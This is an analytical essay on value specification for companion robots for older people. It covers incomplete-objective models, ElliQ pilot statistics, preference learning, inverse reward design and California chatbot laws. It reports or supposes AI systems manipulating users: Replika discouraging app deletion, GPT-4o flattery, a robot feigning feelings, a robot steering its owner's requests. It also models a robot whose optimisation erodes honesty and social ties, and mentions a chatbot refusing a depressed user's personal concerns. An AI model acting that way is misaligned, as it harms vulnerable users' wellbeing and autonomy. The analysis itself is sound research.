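Any list of qualities leaves something out. Eight of the 22 values in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* were missing from the researchers' own cards. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when such omissions cause harm. In their mathematical model, a machine that pursues an incomplete list for long enough uses up whatever the list omits. A robot that nobody told to protect its owner's friendships might therefore damage them instead of leaving them alone.

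### A model of an incomplete list

The model has a person and a robot. The person cares about L attributes of the world, such as honesty or time with friends. The levels of these attributes make up a state, s. Her benefit, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. But time, attention and money are limited, so she can't have as much of everything as she likes. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents this limit, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i cannot fall below a floor, bᵢ.

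The designer gives the robot a score, Ũ, that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, within the constraint, to get the highest score it can. It ignores the other attributes because they don't affect its score.

Suppose the utility function being optimized, Ũ, includes only J of the L attributes that matter, and is continuous and strictly increasing in those J. If the state settles at a point s*, every unlisted attribute k ends up at its minimum value, so s*ₖ = bₖ (Theorem 1).

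Every unlisted quality ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve a listed quality. That would raise the robot's score, so the robot would not yet have finished optimizing.

Theorem 1 doesn't show that the person is worse off, because she may have gained more than she lost. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which there is no limit to how much she can lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation "u-costly" if maximising the robot's score eventually reduces her benefit to u or less.

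Suppose a robot's usefulness U depends on L qualities, but its design is chosen to maximise a score Ũ based on only J of them, where Ũ is continuous and strictly increasing. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which any unlisted quality can make the result arbitrarily bad if it is allowed to fall far enough. More precisely, for every level of usefulness u, every such score and every unlisted quality k, there is a number B such that if the minimum allowed value of that quality, bₖ, is below B, maximising the score brings usefulness down to u or lower. This holds if and only if the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every u. Here s lists the values of all L qualities, and C(s) ≤ 0 means the design is within the available resources. Compactness means the set is closed and bounded, so no quality can rise or fall without limit while the design stays within those resources and usefulness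 stays at or above u.

A compact set is closed and bounded. Here, compactness loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, as when each extra hour of conversation adds less than the one before. The theorem also requires that some unlisted attribute can fall a long way. If both conditions hold, the person ends up worse off, no matter how the robot raises its score or which J attributes the designer chose.

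### Ruth's evenings in numbers

Ruth, the widow whose robot talked to her all evening, can serve as an illustration. Four attributes matter to her: how long the robot talks with her, how much she enjoys it, how honest it is, and her ties to other people. Each is measured in arbitrary units and cannot fall below 0. Their squares can add up to at most 100, and her benefit is the sum of the four attributes. The limit and the sum are the same as in the paper's example about recommending online content. The developer has listed only talk time and enjoyment.

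| | Talk time | Enjoyment | Honesty | Ties | Robot's score | Ruth's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete list helps Ruth at first. Her benefit rises from 16 to 20, the highest total the constraint allows, because she had plenty of honesty and outside company but hardly any conversation at home. After that, the exchange lowers her benefit. Between the last two rows, the robot's score rises by about 1% while Ruth's benefit falls by about 12%, leaving her with less than she had in the first week.

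A developer watching the score would not notice the turn, because the score rises throughout. The robot might take a different path from the one in the table, but if it maximises the sum of the two listed attributes, it will reach the same end point.

Listing more attributes helps, but less than one might hope. Ruth would end up with a benefit of 10 if only talk time were listed and 17.3 if three attributes were. The higher figure is better than in the first week, but the fourth attribute would still fall to zero. If that attribute were honesty, many people would reject the trade-off whatever the total benefit.

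Ruth's losses are fairly small here because nothing can fall below zero. Theorem 2 concerns worse cases, such as a robot that goes from filling her evenings to setting her against her sister. The sum of squares cannot represent such cases, because lowering an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

### Changing the list as things change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person replace the robot's list at regular intervals or switch the robot off. In the worst case she gains nothing from this, because the robot might destroy much of an unlisted quality for a tiny gain in a listed one, so her only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which lowers unlisted qualities only as far as it must to raise the listed ones.

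With an efficient robot, the designer should list the attributes with the highest sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

or roughly the extra benefit from spending a little more of the limited resources on it. Theorem 3 says that if the list consists of the J attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities, and the score values them as the person does, then any small enough change that raises the score also raises her benefit. The designer can then check the result, write a new list and repeat. Each round brings an improvement until the top J + 1 attributes are equally sensitive, as long as the robot doesn't change things too much between checks. The proof also assumes that U and C are smooth, U is concave and C is convex, which again amounts to diminishing returns.

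In Ruth's case, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). In the first week, talk time and enjoyment each have a sensitivity of 0.5, while honesty and ties each have about 0.07, so the developer listed the right two. When all four reach 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1 and the robot should stop. By the third row the figures have swapped, and the developer should list honesty and ties instead. The robot's success in raising talk time and enjoyment made the original list wrong, even if Ruth's preferences never changed.

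This remedy requires somebody to look at all four attributes at every check, including those not on the list. A developer who had never thought about Ruth's sister wouldn't know to look. The checks also have to be frequent. Ruth stopped phoning her sister within two months, so a yearly review would have come too late.

Another remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything that isn't on its list. In the first week, Ruth's robot then couldn't improve anything, because honesty and ties already take up 98 of the 100 units. Combining the two remedies works better in theory. If the designer lists only the most and least sensitive attributes, holds the others constant and keeps updating the list, the person eventually reaches the best possible state. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that making a robot protect a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

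### How well the model fits a companion robot

Many companion robots don't pursue a score this hard. A doll with recorded lines doesn't maximise anything, and a robot running on a language model bought from a supplier may not learn from its owner. Such a robot might take Ruth from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4), for a benefit of 18.8, and stay there. But the manufacturer can do the maximising instead. If it keeps every software update that increases daily use and drops the rest, its robots will move down the table over the years, even though none of them learns anything.

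Qualities can also rise together. Ruth may enjoy the robot more because it is honest, and a call to her sister gives her something to tell it afterwards. In the model, this can happen only while there are resources to spare. Suppose honesty and ties had started at 4 instead of 7. The robot could then have raised talk time and enjoyment to 5.8 each without changing honesty or ties, and Ruth's benefit would have risen from 10 to 19.7. If the robot had then continued to the end of the table, her benefit would have fallen to 14.1, still more than she started with. A badly specified robot can therefore be an improvement for somebody who had little to lose, and many owners of companion robots are very isolated.

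In the model, once the resources run out, nothing can increase unless something else decreases. That is nearly true of Ruth's evenings, since time with the robot is time away from the phone. It is less true of honesty, because telling her the truth takes no longer than flattering her and makes the conversation less enjoyable only when the truth is unwelcome.

### Contracts with gaps

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts, which cannot cover every situation. According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, contracts are incomplete because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through and writing down every case takes too much work. Designers leave qualities out for similar reasons, for example because some are hard to measure. An earlier paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made this comparison and argued that legal and economic research could help with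 alignment.

Suppose Ruth's family hired a woman to keep her company three evenings a week. The contract would cover hours and pay. It probably wouldn't forbid the woman to read Ruth's letters or speak badly of Ruth's sister, and it wouldn't need to. She would know how a decent visitor behaves, she would be embarrassed to be caught, and a court could fill in some of what the contract left out. The robot in the model has only its score to guide it, so any quality the designer forgot to include has no effect on what it does.

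The model is probably too bleak here about robots that use large language models. A language model has learned a lot about decent behaviour from its training text, and would probably avoid insulting Ruth's sister even without a rule against it. But later training can weaken such habits, as it did when GPT-4o began flattering users.

### What New York counted

New York State's Office for the Aging has placed about 900 ElliQ robots in older people's homes, and its programme is a useful example of what people measure and what they don't. The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly* summarises the agency's August 2023 report on its first 800 users, who used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week, for a total of 23 minutes a day. If those figures are averages, interactions averaged less than 46 seconds.

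A month later, Fortune (2023) reported 33.6 interactions a day, and by 2026 Origo was reporting 41. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that people had grown fonder of ElliQ, because a count of interactions could easily include the times they turned it down. The Indian Express' *To stay in her home, she let in an AI robot* describes ElliQ talking unprompted every few hours to Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old in Washington State. In its first days it offered her a game and then a joke, and she declined both.

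The average of 23 minutes a day is reassuring in one way, because time with the robot is unlikely to have replaced many of the average user's phone calls. A few people could still be talking to it all evening.

The agency's best-known result, on loneliness, has been reported in two ways. The Altamont Enterprise reports that the pilot reduced loneliness by 95%, and WAMC (2023), a public radio station, attributes the same claim to Greg Olsen, who runs the agency. In the same month, Fortune has Olsen saying that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness. Infobae's *Nueva York apuesta a robots con inteligencia artificial para combatir la soledad* (2026) reports that 94% of participants say they feel less alone, and describes the evaluations as preliminary.

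Saying that 95% of users became less lonely is very different from saying that loneliness fell by 95%. Suppose 100 people each score 10 on a scale where 0 means not lonely at all. If 95 of them drop to 9 and the other five stay at 10, then 95% are less lonely, but the average has fallen by only 9.5%, to 9.05. A 95% reduction would bring the average down to 0.5, and loneliness would have almost disappeared. It is much more likely that the figure is the share of users who became less lonely. CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely* still reports a 95% reduction in loneliness and isolation, along with a 97% increase in health and wellness. The 97% figure is hard to make sense of except as the share of people who reported some improvement.

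*In the news* (2024), by ElliQ's manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, raises the question of what the 95% means and answers it with the number of interactions a day and the share of them, 75%, that relate to wellbeing. Neither figure measures loneliness, and an interaction may relate to somebody's wellbeing without improving it.

It is also unclear how many people the 95% covers. Small (2026) says in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* that it applies to those who used ElliQ for at least 30 days. That would exclude anyone who gave up in the first month, so the figure, like the later Karotz interviews, may partly reflect who stayed. ICAA's *ROBOPAL ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95 among NYC older adults* (2023) describes the pilot's wellbeing data as unpublished, which makes these details harder for outsiders to check.

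ElliQ may still be helping people. Origo reports that 88% of users in the programme say it has improved their daily lives. Georgeann Krell, a 78-year-old whose husband died in 2025, told CBS News that she talks to it about losing him. But grief often eases with time, and people may be generous about a robot they received free. Self-reports from users alone can't separate these effects from the robot's. Comparing users with people on the waiting list, about 300 according to CBS News, would be a fairly cheap way to start. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) is recruiting older adults for a study of ElliQ, although the study focuses on helping them manage their health at home.

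### Ties and honesty

From Ruth's table, New York has counted talk time and something close to enjoyment. Its figures are less informative about ties to other people. Infobae reports that users took part more often in activities that ElliQ suggested, including contact with relatives. If so, users may be getting more company from both the robot and their families, as critics of the model would expect. But a video call through ElliQ might also replace a phone call that nobody was counting. To find out, the agency would have to record contact by every route, before and after the robot arrived.

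Friends and relatives can also let ties weaken. The Altamont Enterprise quotes a 2020 paper on deception in social robotics, which warns that they might believe a robot was meeting an older person's needs and so spend less time with her. ElliQ could remind its owner to ring her son every Sunday and still not solve this problem, because the son is the one who has stopped visiting. A survey of users might miss the cause, so researchers would need to question relatives as well.

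Honesty is even harder to find in the figures. When ElliQ first met Worrell, it told her it had been worried that it would arrive at the wrong house. In a video on the manufacturer's website, a user called Solveig thanks ElliQ for being her friend, and it thanks her for being its friend too. Lines like these probably make users enjoy ElliQ more, but they describe a worry and a friendship that the machine doesn't have. Krell seems to have allowed for this, since she said that "you have to make sure you know she's a machine", while Solveig says that ElliQ knows when she is sad and calls this empathy. A loneliness score would not show this difference between the two women.

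### Making it hard to leave

Kirk and colleagues give the screen-based example of Replika chatbots that tried to talk users out of deleting the app. This suggests that developers could also overlook how easily a user can leave. Someone choosing a companion is thinking about whether to start using one, so she is unlikely to ask for one that is easy to leave.

A robot would have more ways than a chatbot to make leaving awkward. It could follow its owner to the door, or let its head droop when she said goodnight. This is extrapolated from apps, but testers could easily check it. They could say goodbye to the robot 50 times, in different moods and at different hours, and note whether it ever argued, pleaded or brought up something else to talk about. They should also try to cancel the subscription and see what happens.

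Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, review research on how conversational AI affects people over longer periods. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training systems on immediate preferences, such as ratings of a conversation, with too little attention to later consequences. Conversational AI can provide immediate companionship and relief from loneliness and social anxiety, but the later risks include weaker social skills, withdrawal, and less patience with the ordinary difficulties of human relationships.

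The research Denton and colleagues review has mixed findings. People who already have moderate social networks may become less lonely over the long term with an AI companion, and practising a difficult conversation with an AI can give somebody confidence for the real one. Denton and colleagues also say that training methods are not the only cause of the harms. Lonely people may turn to AI more in the first place, so a link between heavy use and withdrawal wouldn't show which came first. The paper deals with conversational AI in general and reports no experiment of its own, so it is a good source of things to measure in a companion robot but weak evidence that any particular robot does harm.

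Its diagnosis of myopia also differs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which concerns what is missing from the list rather than how far ahead developers look. A robot that planned a whole year ahead to maximise talk time and enjoyment would probably just reach the bottom of the table more reliably. Ruth would benefit only if the developer also measured something new at the end of that year, such as whether she and her sister still spoke. Denton and colleagues do want this, since they call for training that takes account of long-term wellbeing, but the phrase "long-horizon alignment" could encourage a company only to measure satisfaction for longer.

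### When the company closes or the owner dies

People can lose a quality even when nothing is being maximised, because something happens that the designers didn't plan for. Moxie was a robot that used play and conversation to teach emotional and social skills to children aged five to ten. Its manufacturer no longer supports it. The University of British Columbia's Faculty of Arts cites this as a sign of how volatile the industry is.

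Hardly anybody asks for a companion robot that will outlast the company that made it. None of the 22 values from the Swiss nursing home covers this, and people who list patience or warmth assume the robot will be there to show them. If a robot's conversation depends on the manufacturer's servers, it can lose all its good qualities on the day the company stops paying for those servers. A six-year-old might reasonably conclude that her friend had died or had stopped liking her.

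A team that planned from the start for the company's closure could let the robot keep some functions without a connection, promise advance notice, and write a way for the robot to say goodbye. These measures would cost little compared with the robot itself. A company that waits until it is closing may have neither the staff nor the money for them.

A different problem arises when another company buys the robot's manufacturer, because the buyer also gets the robot's records. *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* (2016) describes an invented case in which a manufacturer keeps a user's records until a larger company buys it and adds them to its own file on the user, who is by then 30. In another invented case, an elderly man has gone to bed, and his children sit in the living room with his robot, discussing how they will clear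 out the house after he dies. Because the robot belongs to him, a rule that gives owners access to their robot's records might let him hear the conversation.

The man's death would leave the robot's records without the person who controlled them. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that Clara Xi (spelled "Xie" in the article) is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot, and the secrets it holds, after its user dies. "We don't know the answers," she told the paper. Xi is a doctoral student at the University of Calgary and is doing the research at the University of Manitoba. In an earlier project, described in *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg had older adults help design robots that would protect their privacy from the people around them.

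An owner's death causes problems for a specification because many of its rules depend on her consent. A robot that asks her before telling anyone about her health can no longer ask. If she could tell it to forget a quarrel, nobody can now do that for her without learning about the quarrel. Her daughter may want the stories her mother told the robot about her childhood, but the same records may contain what her mother said about the daughter's marriage. If the owner's husband still lives in the flat, the robot might keep asking him about her back pain.

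It would be better to ask the owner while she is alive which records she wants to leave and to whom, to ask again every year or so, and to delete whatever she hasn't mentioned. Deleting everything would lose the mother's stories, while handing everything over would reveal her secrets to the family, who could never unlearn them. But selective deletion works only if the manufacturer can actually delete the records. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), in which participants discussed robots meant to improve wellbeing, cites a warning that AI systems may be unable to honour the European right to be forgotten, partly because companies use people's data to train their models. To keep a promise to delete records after an owner's death, a manufacturer therefore has to keep her conversations out of its training data from the first day.

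## What can be left for the robot to learn in use?

A team that expects its list of qualities to be incomplete can build a robot that learns some of them from its owner. The robot starts with several guesses about what she wants, gives each a probability, and changes the probabilities as she responds. Ruth's developer wouldn't need to know in advance whether she likes conversation at breakfast. He would still have to decide what counts as evidence of her wishes, and how the robot should behave while it has very little evidence.

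### From choices to a reward function

A robot can learn a reward function from its owner's comparisons as follows.

1. The developer chooses features, which are things the robot can detect and its owner might care about, such as whether it speaks first and how long it talks.
2. The software gives each feature a weight. The reward for a morning is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight.
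3. The owner says which of two mornings she preferred.
4. The software adjusts the weights to make her answers more probable.
5. The robot plans its next mornings with the new weights, and the developer repeats the comparison when the estimates are still vague.

For step 4, the software can use the Bradley-Terry model, with exp(R) in place of the weight of a value:

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

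Here R(A) is the reward for morning A. Suppose Ruth compares pairs of mornings that differ only in whether the robot speaks first, and three times out of four she prefers the one where it waits. The odds are three to one, so the rewards differ by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and speaking first gets a weight of −1.1. The robot can apply that weight in the afternoon too, without having asked her about afternoons. This saves her a lot of questions if she dislikes being spoken to first, but it is a mistake if she is only slow to wake up.

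Few owners want to fill in comparisons in daily life, so corrections are often more practical. If Ruth says "not now" or turns the volume down, the software can treat this as a comparison in which she preferred a quieter robot to the one she had. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) list other behaviour that researchers have used as evidence of what people want, including demonstrations and the signals people give when steering a robot by hand.

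### One refusal

A single correction can change the robot's estimate considerably. Suppose the robot reminds Ruth to drink some water, and the developer has allowed for two hypotheses, initially equally probable, that she wants such reminders or that she doesn't. Someone who wants reminders might refuse 20% of them, while someone who doesn't might refuse 80%. If Ruth refuses, her refusal is four times as likely if she doesn't want reminders, so the probability that she wants them falls from 50% to 20%.

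| | Wants reminders | Doesn't want them |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a refusal | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The two multiplied | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Probability after (divided by their sum, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A second refusal would raise the probability of "no" to 16/17, or about 0.94. If she accepted the second reminder instead, the two hypotheses would be equally probable again. The calculation treats each refusal as independent evidence, which is wrong if both came from one bad mood.

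The probability alone isn't enough to decide whether the robot should remind her again. Suppose a welcome reminder earns 5 points and an unwelcome one loses 1. After one refusal, another reminder earns 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 points on average, so the robot tries again. After two refusals the average is about −0.65, and it stops. If the developer had made a welcome reminder worth 50 points, perhaps because it concerned tablets, the robot would stop only after the third refusal. Even when the robot learns from use, somebody still has to decide how much annoyance is acceptable to get her to drink a glass of water.

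Asking is usually better than trying again. If Ruth answers truthfully, the robot will remind her only if she wants it, which is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 point on average instead of 0.2. So asking is worthwhile unless the question annoys her by more than 0.8 points, and her answer will also be useful tomorrow.

### The designer's objective as a clue

A robot can apply the same reasoning to its developer's instructions. In inverse reward design, it treats the reward function as evidence of what the developer wanted, and takes into account the situations the developer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets that the robot might meet lava, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive through it.

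The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are designing for. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*ᵀφ̃)

where w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote, w\* is the set she really wanted, and M̃ is the environment she had in mind. φ̃ records how much of each feature, such as grass, the robot would meet on average if it followed w̃ there, and β says how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then turns this round, as it did with Ruth's refusal, to give the probability of each w\*. There was no lava in Alice's environment, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it explain her choice equally well. The robot ends up fairly sure about grass and unsure about lava, which is the right way round.

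A ringing phone could be a companion robot's equivalent of the lava, a situation missing from its developer's tests. The developer of Ruth's robot might award it one point for each minute of conversation, having tested it only with volunteers who were alone and had switched off their phones. He may have wanted the robot to talk whatever happened, or to talk unless somebody else wanted to speak to her. The robot would have behaved the same way in his tests in either case. When Ruth's sister rings, talking over the phone might be worth 1 point under the first wish and −10 under the second, while falling silent is worth 0 under both. A robot that chooses the action whose worst possible result is least bad will fall silent, even though its developer never mentioned telephones.

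Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in simulated grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. Robots that used the method and planned for the worst case crossed the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had given the robot no category for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when software first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target, because the software was likely to label some lava as target. A companion robot that receives only a transcript of its owner's speech has a similar handicap, because the transcript may leave out a sob.

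These experiments don't show that the method works with people, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left human studies for later. They also point out that a cautious robot avoids good surprises along with bad ones. A companion that withdrew from everything absent from its tests, such as a new grandchild, would be dull company. Worst-case planning also needs a safe fallback, and silence is safe when the phone rings but not when Ruth has fallen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will help. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes asking the user such questions about the situations where the system is least certain, though the system would need good ways to explain that uncertainty to her.

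A more basic limit is that inverse reward design recovers what the designer wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and approximately succeeds in writing one that serves it. If the company that makes Ruth's robot wants her to talk for as long as possible, the method will correctly infer this and her sister will be no better off, so the robot also needs evidence from Ruth.

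### Would people want a robot to work it out?

Abbo and Belpaeme, who both later worked on the HRI Value Compass, asked 17 people aged 15 to 29 from northern Italy to design home robots that understand human values (*Users’ Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, 2023). In four focus groups, a facilitator explained the idea with examples such as a robot that knows what it may tell guests. Participants produced 12 designs on paper, discussed the risks, and each wrote an imaginary tweet about living with the robot.

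Most of the designs had built-in rules that the robot could not break, such as not harming people. Two design groups wanted to teach the robot values by voice command. Only one suggested that it could also infer them from its sensors, and another imagined a robot that began with basic tasks and learned by imitating its user. Participants were more willing to let the robot work out particular arrangements. They thought it could learn from their habits which rooms to stay out of, or they could tell it.

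Nine of the 12 groups also said the robot needed an owner or administrator to obey when orders conflicted, while two thought it should work out whom to obey from the family hierarchy. One participant had the better idea that the robot should ask why. In his example, one person tells the robot to clear the table and another tells it not to. When the robot asks, the second person explains that he wants another glass of water. His answer is more useful than several comparisons because the robot learns from it what the disagreement is about. It might have concluded from the conflicting orders alone that he prefers a messy table.

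This is weak evidence about companion robots because the participants were young, companionship was an important part of only four designs, and the facilitator's example had suggested discretion to them before they started drawing. But their privacy worries are relevant to learning. Many wanted the robot to do all its computing at home and send nothing to outside services. A robot has to observe its owner a good deal to infer her values, so the more it learns this way, the more its maker has to do to keep the computing and data at home.

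Abbo and Belpaeme concluded that people were largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might not match their values. If so, a manufacturer cannot assume that owners will notice a mismatch and correct it. The manufacturer would have to tell owners that the robot learns from their corrections, and let them see what it has learned.

### Where learning goes wrong

A robot can't learn a preference that its software has no way to represent. Ruth may want reminders except when she is on the phone, but neither hypothesis in the table allows for this. As she accepts some reminders and refuses others, the robot's estimate swings back and forth. More data won't settle it until somebody adds a feature for whether she is on the phone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note more generally that their method cannot be expected to work unless something close to the true reward is among the candidates. So the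 team still has to list in advance what the robot should notice, but not everything it should do in response.

The owner also has to put up with the robot's early mistakes. For Ruth, two unwanted reminders are a small nuisance. A woman with dementia might be frightened each time an unfamiliar voice spoke, and the software might not count her pushing the robot away as a refusal. Some mistakes can't be undone once the robot has learned from them. If it mentioned its owner's back in front of a neighbour, it could learn that she minds, but the neighbour would already know.

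Developers can reduce early mistakes by starting from what similar owners wanted. If 90% of them disliked reminders, the robot could start with a 0.9 probability that a new owner dislikes them too. One accepted reminder would lower that probability only to about 0.69, so an owner who wanted reminders would have to accept two before the robot's estimate favored giving them. But with such a high starting probability, the robot might never offer her one to accept. Owners with unusual wishes, whom learning was supposed to help most, would then have to ask for what they want.

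Silence is especially easy to misread. If Ruth says nothing after a reminder, she may have agreed, missed it because she left her hearing aid in the bedroom, or decided that answering isn't worth the trouble. If silence is equally likely whether or not she wants reminders, it shouldn't change the robot's estimate of whether she does. But if the developer counts silence as acceptance, and treats acceptance as four times as likely if she wants reminders as if she doesn't, three silent mornings would move the odds that she wants them from even to 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98%.

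Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a problem with systems that learn a different reward for each context. Suppose Ruth can ask for conversation or for quiet, and the robot gets 8 points an hour for conversation but only 2 for quiet. If it maximises its total over the day, it has an incentive to get her to ask for conversation. They suggest a system that ranks outcomes only within the same sequence of contexts, so it would not compare a day of conversation with a day of quiet. The robot would then do its best with whichever day Ruth chose and have no reason to prefer a day with more conversation. They said it was unclear how to engineer this at scale.

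Even a robot without that incentive is trying to learn people's preferences, which, as Kirk and colleagues argue, change within the relationship itself.

### What does a good companion do?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People form preferences from their values and reasons, often have no preference between two very different options, and sometimes want things that nobody should help them get. The paper proposes aligning a system with the standards for its role instead. For a general-purpose assistant, this means asking what a good assistant would do.

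They argue that developers already do something like this without saying so. When people compare a language model's replies during training, they usually judge which one is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would personally enjoy. Their choices are evidence of a standard, which the model then learns approximately.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that her wishes in one context carry over to another. It helps her with hard choices without pretending that one option is best. It can put her values ahead of a passing request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm them. The assistant still has to learn each person's preferences, but its role determines how it should act on them.

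This would help the developer of Ruth's robot, who could say that a good companion doesn't compete with Ruth's sister for her evenings, and wouldn't have to decide whether Ruth's outlook before or after two months of conversation was the true one. The role could also settle how the robot uses an estimate. If it estimated a 0.8 probability that Ruth doesn't want reminders, it might ask her once, accept her answer and never try to make her feel guilty.

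But "assistant" is a much clearer role than "companion". In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) show how much an AI's proper behaviour depends on its role. They imagine a chatbot that tells a lonely, depressed user it can't discuss personal matters and suggests looking elsewhere. That could be a sensible limit for a maths tutor, but it would look like a fault in a wellness app's mental health screener. A companion robot that gave this answer would have failed at its main job.

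Earp and colleagues sort relationship norms by four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. These functions apply roughly as follows to two human roles that a companion robot might copy.

| Function | Friend | Hired companion | What the designer has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Each looks after the other | Care runs mainly one way | May the robot invite its owner to look after it? |
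| Transaction | Neither keeps accounts | One pays the other | May it recommend a product or mention the subscription? |
| Hierarchy | Neither gives orders | The employer decides, within limits | May it press her to go for a walk? |
| Mating | Outside the role | Outside the role | What should it do if she falls in love with it? |

The hired companion seems the better model. It doesn't require the robot to have feelings, and it makes clear that somebody is paying. It would also have suited the people in Hertfordshire who wanted an assistant and not a friend. However, it leaves out the pleasure that owners take in looking after their robots. A rule that only the robot may give care might have taken that pleasure from the woman who put a cooling agent beside her RoBoHoN on a hot day.

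Neither human role transfers completely to a robot. Human companions get tired and go home, so they don't need a rule about when to stop talking. A robot does not tire, which Earp and colleagues list among the differences that matter, so its designer has to set that limit. Earp and colleagues also describe relationships with AI as layered, because the provider stands between the two parties and shapes what happens. A hired companion who sent an agency a transcript of every conversation would soon lose the job, but a robot may do this simply because of where its software runs.

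Roles can reflect prejudice too. Two relatives in the Swiss nursing home wanted the robot to show polite authority, and many people might agree that old people should be treated this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many social norms are oppressive, and want the people affected to negotiate the norms for each kind of system. Older people were only a small share of the Swiss interviewees, and they would need a larger part in negotiating the norms for companion robots. They would still disagree with each other, as Gwen and Beth did in Australia, so a designer might end up offering owners a choice of two or three roles.

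### What the law fixes in advance

Legislators have started to settle some of these norms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines them as AI systems with a natural language interface that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions.

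The definition doesn't mention a body, so it probably covers a robot such as ElliQ. It would not cover Paro, which has no language, and it may not cover a doll with recorded lines, whose replies may not be adaptive enough. The law exempts stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses. Companies sell talking companion robots because they do both, so the exemption probably doesn't apply to them. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that companies may be unsure when repeated interactions count as "sustained".

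The law sets few requirements for robots used by adults. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Few people would mistake a tabletop robot for a human, so this duty will seldom apply, even if the owner believes that the robot misses her. The more useful requirement is a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The manufacturer cannot leave the robot to learn this protocol in use.

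California has gone much further for children. In September 2026 it passed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). The law uses the same definition of a companion chatbot, and its main duties begin in July 2027. For users under 18, it requires several of the qualities that designers argue about (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

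| Quality | What the operator must do for a child |
|---|---|
| Honesty about itself | Take reasonable measures to stop claims that the chatbot is conscious, human or capable of emotion |
| Sincerity | Take reasonable measures against excessive praise and flattery |
| Ease of leaving | Take reasonable measures to stop it discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child must return often |
| Room for other people | Take reasonable measures to stop it encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from taking worries to a suitable adult |
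| Restraint | By default, limit use to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, with no push notifications |

Only a parent can change those defaults. Another default limits what the robot can learn by switching off "persistent conversational memory", which means using past conversations in future ones, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. The law exempts information needed for user preferences, so a robot could presumably remember that a child dislikes being woken by music. By default, it could not bring up what she said last week about her best friend, though many adults would consider that kind of memory the whole point of a companion.

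Adam's Law also deletes Senate Bill 243's rules for users known to be minors, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, so there may be six months in 2027 when neither the old rules nor the new ones are in force.

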